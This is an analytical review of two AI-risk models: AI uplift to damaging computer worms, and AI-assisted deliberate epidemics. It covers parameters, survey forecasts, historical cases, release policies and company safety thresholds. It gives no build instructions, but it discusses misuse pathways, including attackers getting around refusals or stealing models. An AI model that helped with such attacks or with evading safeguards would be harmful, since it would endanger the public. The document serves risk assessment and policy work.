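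The model also assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability, which is awkward for large groups. The hypothetical study found that a quarter of lone professionals can make the tool, but the model treats this as a one-in-four chance that all of them can. The survey put the number of lone professionals at 10,000 to 100,000. If willing hackers appear independently, an 85% chance of at least one implies an average of 1.9. If each has a one-in-four chance of being able to make the tool, and the remaining work is certain to succeed, the chance of at least one worm is 38%, compared with 21% under the model's formula. Halstead and Righetti say that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better.

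### Why the model can show only a change in frequency

The model uses the same range of damage per worm, $1 billion to $150 billion, with and without the uplift, so expected damage can rise only if a worm becomes more likely. It therefore treats uplift as a change in attack frequency.

The model also counts only the first major worm of the year. A first attack might prompt better defenses or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti didn't want to guess which effect would be larger. But this choice limits the modeled uplift, because the chance of a first worm can rise at most 2.6-fold from the median expert's baseline of 38%, even if a new worm appeared every month.

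The model bases its damage range on WannaCry and NotPetya. The estimate for NotPetya, about $10 billion, relies mainly on Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who found $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies and another $7.3 billion among those companies' customers. The total leaves out Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections, but includes some sales that companies merely delayed or lost to rivals. Dividing $10 billion by roughly 670,000 infections gives about $15,000 each, although Halstead and Righetti use $17,000. At $17,000 each, WannaCry's 230,000 infections would have cost about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each computer. Scaling up from WannaCry's costs to England's health service instead gives about $1 billion.

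Both worms could have done much more harm. WannaCry contained a kill switch that a researcher triggered after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. A simple extrapolation of WannaCry's early growth gives $3.9 trillion in damage, but Halstead and Righetti reject figures that high because spread slows as uninfected computers run out, and a company that has already shut down loses little more from further infections. Halstead and Righetti base the upper end of their range on scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's, which run from $85 billion to $193 billion.

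The lower end of the damage range is less settled, because the chapter on damage proposes $10 billion but the risk model uses $1 billion. If damage has a lognormal distribution and the range covers 90% of outcomes, the mean is $39 billion with a lower end of $1 billion and $54 billion with a lower end of $10 billion. The choice changes the results in dollars but not the relative uplift.

Halstead and Righetti themselves give three reasons to expect AI to raise severity: it could reduce the errors that limit a worm's damage, help attackers who want broad destruction, and find flaws that have no fix yet. The tail exponent could also fall. A worm's damage grows roughly exponentially until something slows or stops it, so faster growth or a slower response would make the tail heavier, as in the earlier model of planning time. The model also excludes worms that change their own code after release.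 Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports on a prototype that learns as it spreads, confined to an isolated virtual environment.

### The historical record and the model's results

Between 2009 and 2025, two data-damaging worms each cost at least $1 billion, which implies about a 13% chance of such a worm each year. Together they cost $11 billion, an average of roughly $0.7 billion a year, which Halstead and Righetti describe as on the order of $1 billion.

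Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from one every 2 years to one every 66. The worms also weren't independent, because both used the leaked tools, so an analyst could reasonably count them as one episode.

The leak is the closest real case to the assumed uplift, because it suddenly gave everyone tools that few could make. Two states used them in major worms within months, which supports the idea that removing the bottleneck raises attack frequency. But no individual hacker released a major worm with them, although many had presumably been willing. The remaining work may have been too hard, or hackers may have had too little time, since fixes were already available and the tools would have worked well for only about three months.

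In the model, the uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The 90% intervals span one to two orders of magnitude. These figures assume that defenders gain nothing from the same AI.

### Testing the choice with direct forecasts

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the risk without using the model. They gave the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the total damage they expected from all data-damaging worms that year. If AI only made worms more frequent, the yearly rate of $10 billion worms and the expected damage would rise by the same factor. The table shows the chances as yearly rates, calculated with the formula given earlier, F = −ln(1 − P).

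| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, baseline | 12% | 5% |
| Chance with the uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Increase in the chance | 3.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Increase in the yearly rate | 4.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Expected damage, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage with the uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |
| Increase in expected damage | 4.5-fold | 3.3-fold |

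The two increases are nearly equal in both groups, as they would be if almost all the uplift were in frequency. For the experts, converting the chances to rates removes most of the gap between the 3.5-fold and 4.5-fold increases.

The match doesn't rule out a change in scale. Respondents also gave chances for different ranges of total annual damage. The median expert gave a baseline chance of 0.095% to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. Comparing these chances with those for a $10 billion worm implies a tail exponent of about 1.06 for experts and 0.86 for superforecasters. These exponents are approximate because one question was about single worms and the other was about annual totals. When the exponent is close to 1, doubling either the number of worms or the damage from every worm roughly doubles both the rate of $10 billion worms and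 the expected damage.

The test is better at detecting a heavier tail. If the rate of $10 billion worms rose 4.2-fold and the experts' exponent also fell from 1.06 to 0.9, expected damage would rise about sevenfold with a damage limit of $10 trillion, to roughly $100 billion instead of $67 billion. This is only weak evidence against a large change in the exponent, because with at most eight experts, one or two different answers could have moved the median that far.

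The medians also come from separate questions, so the expert who gave the median chance may not be the one who gave the median damage. The forecasts for each damage range would allow a better test. If only frequency changed, the median expert's chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would rise from about 0.1% to 0.4%. If the exponent also fell to 0.9, it would rise to about 0.8%. Halstead and Righetti also collected these forecasts with the uplift, but they discuss specific values only for the baseline.

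### Why the authors doubt the survey's baseline

Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage forecasts of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the gap, since the largest ones should do most of the damage. They put more weight on their other estimates. For one of these, they combined the same respondents' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm with damage of $10 billion to $100 billion. This gave a median of $2.4 billion a year for experts and $990 million for superforecasters.

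The respondents' frequencies fit the record reasonably well. Even at the experts' 12% a year, there is about a 40% chance of at most one such worm in 16 years. The disagreement is mostly about severity. If damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion averages $5.5 trillion, a 0.1% annual chance of such damage adds more than $5 billion to the expected annual total. That is about a third of the experts' baseline and half of the superforecasters'. Sixteen years of history can't show whether a once-in-1,000-years loss is possible, but such a loss would far exceed the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti consider a rough upper limit.

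The doubtful baseline affects the dollar increase more than the relative uplift. Taken literally, the survey implies that the uplift adds $52 billion a year by the median expert's estimate and $23 billion by the median superforecaster's. Applying the survey's relative increases to a historical baseline of $1 billion gives an increase of only $2 billion to $4 billion, which is within the risk model's range.

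### Accidental damage by less skilled attackers

Respondents thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage by accident, because they would aim their worms poorly. Much of NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine may have been unintended, which suggests that even a skilled state can lose control of a worm. But mistakes can also limit harm. Errors in WannaCry's code and payment system reduced what its makers earned, and its built-in kill switch cut the attack short.

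If new attackers' worms differ in severity from existing ones, more attempts can change the average damage per worm. Suppose states release one major worm every 20 years, at an average cost of $10 billion, and AI leads individuals to release another every ten years, tripling the overall frequency. If the individuals' worms cost $20 billion on average, expected damage rises fivefold, from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion a year. If they cost $5 billion, expected damage only doubles. The survey's nearly equal increases suggest either that respondents expected little difference in severity or that opposing effects roughly canceled out.

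### How release policies would affect different attackers

The first wave compared unrestricted release with two alternatives. Under one, companies keep the AI model on their own servers, train it to refuse dangerous requests and try to block ways around the refusals. Under the other, selected defenders get four months of unrestricted access before anyone can download the model. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected either policy to reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

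They expected refusals and monitoring to stop mainly hobbyists and lone professionals. More sophisticated groups could get around the safeguards or steal the model, and might sell its abilities to others. How much safeguards help therefore depends on who causes the risk. In the earlier example where AI makes all the remaining work certain to succeed, lone professionals account for nearly all the increase from 4% to 25%, so stopping them would almost eliminate the uplift. Safeguards would help much less if most of the added risk came from criminal teams or states.

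Early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. This could lower the success rate and also reduce severity by leaving fewer computers open to each worm. The survey asked only about worms causing more than $10 billion in damage, so either effect would appear as a lower frequency of such worms. Some respondents thought four months was too short to fix enough flaws, and others argued that the eventual public release would undo much of the benefit.

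Halstead and Righetti expect AI to raise the risk most in the first two weeks to three months, while users are still installing fixes. After 6 to 12 months, defenders may begin to benefit as software that companies have checked with AI replaces older versions. An annual forecast can hide this pattern. If the rate of major worms rose tenfold for three months and then returned to normal, the average for the year would be 3.25 times the baseline, close to the superforecasters' estimate.

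### Models released since the survey

The median expert expected the assumed uplift in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative, because both waves of forecasting ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. On one test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

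They still don't think the uplift has happened, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote. None of the attacks it had demonstrated met every part of their definition of an elite exploit, and those results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, not from moderately skilled people working alone. But they find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model this capable would be enough to provide the uplift. They also cite an estimate that openly available models are about six months behind the best ones. With that lag, an open model could have matched Mythos Preview by about October 2026.

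## A model of deliberately caused epidemics

The worm model kept damage per attack fixed, so AI could only make attacks more frequent. In another GovAI model, AI can also change their severity. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly risk that one person or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. In the first scenario, AI gives many more people the ability to make a virus, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. In the second, AI also makes the resulting epidemics deadlier. That adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year, although an epidemic is only slightly more likely than in the first scenario.

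### Six parameters

The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × escalation × deaths per epidemic

"People" counts everyone with enough money to make an attempt. Laboratory success is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. Operational success is the share of those people who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police. Willingness is the chance that a capable person spends at least a month trying in a given year. Escalation is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people.

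Righetti chose the values by judgment, based on past cases, expert interviews and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The first four quantities differ between three groups. In the table, an arrow leads from the baseline to the first AI scenario, and the figures in the last two rows are products of those above them.

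| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
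| Attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

(The original tables label operational success as the share who would be stopped, but the calculations use it as the share who would succeed.)

In the model, an attack by any group has a 20% chance of escalating into an epidemic. Multiplying the total yearly rate of attacks by 20% gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from Righetti's simulation.

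### Why eleven times as many capable people means seven times the risk

The first scenario assumes that, in a randomized trial, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make the virus within three months, and that a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The Active Site trial found no significant gain of this kind with mid-2025 models.

In the simulation, the number of capable people rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because nearly all the newly capable people come from groups that are less willing to attack. PhDs make up about a sixth of capable people at baseline but account for three-quarters of the expected attacks, because Righetti assumes they are 10 to 30 times as willing as the others.

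Even the sevenfold rise depends on an assumption about motivation. Righetti doubles willingness among people without PhDs, reasoning that more of them would try if their odds of success were better. Without that doubling, the figures in the table give a 4.2-fold rise. If people who lack the skill are as willing to try as people who have it, the number of attempts doubles in this scenario and each is 3.5 times as likely to cause an epidemic.

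The model keeps operational success the same, although AI is supposed to help with planning. Righetti assumes that this help is roughly offset because the few graduates who can make a virus today are probably unusually able and determined, and those who could do it only with AI would be less so. The text describes raising the graduates' operational success to 50%, but the main tables use 26%. If it were 50% for both groups without PhDs, the risk would rise almost tenfold instead of sevenfold.

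To raise the overall success rate to 11%, AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up within a year. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on an attack, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Most of the graduates expected to succeed at baseline are in that 8%, but even if AI made success certain for everyone in the group, the overall rate would stay below 11%.

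The model's parts also reinforce one another. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves the central estimate below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both puts the estimate above 100,000.

### Deadlier epidemics

In the second scenario, AI or another technology also helps attackers find a virus that could cause an epidemic comparable to COVID-19. The number of capable people stays at 981,000. Escalation rises from 20% to 30%, and the central figure for deaths per epidemic rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic reaches only 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

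The range for deaths per epidemic changes more than its central figure. In the first scenario, the 90% range is 100,000 to 10 million. In the second, the lower end stays the same and the upper end rises to 100 million, so the most severe epidemics gain most. If each range describes how individual epidemics differ and follows a lognormal distribution, the yearly chances are:

| Deaths of at least | Baseline | More capable people | More capable people and deadlier epidemics |
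|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| 10 million | 0.0075% | 0.053% | 0.38% |
| 100 million | 0.000075% | 0.00053% | 0.065% |

Increasing the number of capable people makes epidemics seven times as likely, whatever their size. In the second scenario, epidemics overall are about nine times as likely as at baseline, but those that kill at least 10 million people are about 50 times as likely, and those that kill at least 100 million are almost 900 times as likely. Someone who looked only at the first row would see little difference between the two AI scenarios.

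### Why the headline figures don't multiply

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year, although a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people works out to 3,750. The 2,000 is the median of the simulated results, while 2.5 million is close to the mean of a skewed distribution. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of its range, so the median here is 1 million. Using medians for deaths per epidemic gives results much closer to the published ones.

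| | Baseline | More capable people | More capable people and deadlier epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Stated deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| Chance × stated deaths | 3,750 | 26,000 | 130,000 |
| Median deaths per epidemic | 1 million | 1 million | 3.2 million |
| Chance × median deaths | 1,500 | 10,500 | 41,000 |
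| Published deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

Escalation has the same problem. Raising its probability from 20% to 30% should make an epidemic 1.5 times as likely, but the published chance is only 1.24 times as high. The medians of the two ranges, 10–40% and 10–60%, are 20% and 24.5%, which explains nearly all of the difference.

Cost-benefit decisions require averages, which are much higher than these medians. If the chance of an epidemic and its death toll are independent and both lognormal, the published ranges imply average deaths of about 9,000 a year at baseline, 70,000 in the first scenario and 930,000 in the second. In the second scenario, leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people would cut the average to about 320,000 deaths a year and the mean deaths per epidemic from 29 million to 9.8 million, close to the 10 million that Righetti gives.

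### How deadly epidemics have been

Righetti based the model's severity estimates on natural epidemics because there was no record of deliberate ones to use. One of the main sources, *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), lists 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with enough information to calculate the severity of 182.

Marani and colleagues measured severity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The distribution of severity has a tail exponent of 0.71, so its mean is infinite unless severity has a limit. One severity distribution fitted the whole period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. They therefore let frequency change over time and kept the severity distribution fixed. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event at the time and is a once-in-400-years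 event today.

Righetti converted yearly deaths to total deaths by assuming that an epidemic lasts two years. For a population of 8 billion, the fitted distribution gives these results for epidemics with at least 16,000 deaths, the smallest death toll it covers. Any death toll above the limit counts as equal to the limit.

| Largest possible death toll | Mean deaths per epidemic | Deaths a year at a 0.15% chance | Deaths a year at a 1.05% chance |
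|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.1 million | 1,700 | 12,000 |
| 100 million | 2.6 million | 3,900 | 27,000 |
| 1 billion | 5.4 million | 8,100 | 57,000 |
| 8 billion | 10 million | 15,000 | 110,000 |

Changing the limit from the value in the top row to the value in the bottom row raises expected deaths ninefold, more than the sevenfold rise from AI in the first scenario. As in the worm model, the choice of limit changes the amount of added harm but not the relative uplift.

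Righetti found the same sensitivity when comparing sources. Most gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Under the baseline model's range, about one in 2,000 epidemics would kill more than 100 million people, compared with one in 116 under the distribution fitted by Marani and colleagues. Surveyed forecasters, especially the subject experts, also thought human-caused epidemics of this size were far less likely than the historical record implies.

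Natural epidemics may be a poor guide to deliberate ones, which could be less or more severe. Attackers might use whichever virus is easiest to make instead of the deadliest, but they would be trying to cause harm. The historical data also exclude epidemics ended by vaccines or effective treatments, and all epidemics after 1945, so they show little about how well modern medicine would limit a new one.

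### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject experts and five superforecasters read a draft and made their own estimates. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For the experts, each figure is the median of their answers.

| | Baseline | More capable people | More capable people and deadlier epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) | 981,000 |
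| Capable people, experts | 75,000 (20,000–238,000) | 350,000 (50,000–850,000) | 350,000 (50,000–2.9 million) |
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Yearly chance, experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Deaths a year, experts | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

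Compared with Righetti, the experts expected a smaller effect from a larger number of capable people and a greater effect from deadlier epidemics. Their estimate of yearly deaths rose almost tenfold from the first AI scenario to the second, compared with 3.7-fold in the original model. Across all 11 reviewers, the median estimates for the first scenario were a 0.6% chance and 8,000 deaths a year.

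This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the reviewers had already seen the author's numbers and reasoning. Individual answers also varied widely, and some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap.

The model assumes that epidemics are equally severe whichever group causes them. One reviewer disagreed, expecting PhDs in molecular biology to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. If epidemics caused by people without PhDs were one hundredth as deadly, AI would only double expected deaths in the first scenario. It would still make epidemics seven times as likely, but most of the additional ones would be comparatively small.

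### Lowering barriers and raising the ceiling

The two scenarios resemble a distinction that Sandbrink (2023) drew between two kinds of AI in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Language models mainly lower barriers to misuse by making existing knowledge available to more people. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help design proteins or other agents, mainly raise the maximum harm that a skilled attacker could do. Used together, they could enable many people to do that greater harm.

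Righetti doesn't model a higher ceiling without lower barriers. Applying the same 3.7-fold increase to the baseline gives a rough estimate for that case.

| Expected deaths a year | Same ceiling | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Few capable people | 2,000 | about 7,400 |
| Many capable people | 14,000 | 52,000 |

Raising the ceiling adds about 5,400 deaths a year when few people are capable of an attack, and 38,000 when many are. The benefit of restricting design tools therefore depends on how far language models have already lowered the barriers, and the benefit of restricting language models depends on how far design tools have already raised the ceiling.

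Types of tool match types of uplift only approximately. Sandbrink expected design tools to lower barriers too if their designs no longer needed laboratory testing, and thought language models might eventually surpass them at design. Raising the maximum possible harm could also lead to more attempts, because governments would find weapons with more predictable effects more attractive. Even the belief that AI makes laboratory work easy could encourage more people to try. In 2023, Sandbrink described these risks as largely speculative. Design tools have multiplied since then, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

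### How company thresholds treat novices and experts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for these two dangers. The first concerns AI that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and use them. The second concerns novel weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as COVID-19. An AI system crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic (2026) revised the second threshold in May to match the threat more closely.

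The recommended safeguards differ too. For known weapons, a developer should make a strong case that its AI doesn't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the safeguards should also hold against well-funded groups that try to get around them or steal the model. Anthropic recommends these safeguards to the whole industry and does not promise to follow them regardless of what its competitors do. The policy has no separate threshold for novices who can make novel weapons, although a system that crossed both thresholds would need both sets of safeguards.

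Neither threshold gives a probability or a number of deaths, and "significantly" could mean many things. In Righetti's model, doubling the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 2% would raise the total risk by only 19% if nothing else changed. A company could reasonably call that either a large uplift for novices or a small uplift in risk.

Righetti argues that the first scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion. But the model counts only epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, so each would meet the definition, with or without AI. Deciding whether a system is too dangerous also requires setting a limit on the acceptable probability of such an epidemic.

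### The dispute over lone attackers

Skeptics doubt that lone attackers would try to cause an epidemic or could succeed. Righetti cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) as an example of the view that discussion of AI-assisted biological attacks is speculative. Skeptics have good reason for doubt, since one review cited in the model's appendix found that biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and they can get it with much less work by using bombs and guns. An epidemic could also kill the people they claim to represent.

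The skeptics also argue that laboratory work requires practical skill that written advice can't supply. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that even supervised students need months to carry out such procedures. One reviewer added that a person who is good at the science may be terrible at keeping a plot secret.

But past attackers may have avoided epidemics because they were too difficult to cause, an obstacle AI might remove. Lone attackers also have fewer allies whom an epidemic might harm. Sandbrink divided practical skill into physical technique, which a chatbot may do little to improve, and unwritten adjustments to a procedure, which it could explain. Many of the best-known failures also date from the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory methods have become simpler since. Better trials could help settle the dispute over practical skill, although experts consulted by the Federation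 of American Scientists (2026) warned that unwritten skills and variable biological data make uplift hard to measure.

Willingness is much harder to test, partly because public records miss some plots. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison. The United States has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, but some experts believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. That figure is only their opinion. Ricin also doesn't spread from person to person, so someone willing to use it may not be willing to start an epidemic.

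Righetti's own estimates of willingness also vary widely. Past cases suggest about one attempt a year per 100 million science graduates, and a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests one per 10 million people. The model uses one per 33 million graduates, but in an appendix Righetti puts the chance for an ordinary person at about one in a billion, roughly 30 times lower. If willingness among everyone without a PhD were lower by the same factor, the first scenario would raise the risk 2.2-fold instead of sevenfold, and people with PhDs would account for almost 90% of the expected attacks.
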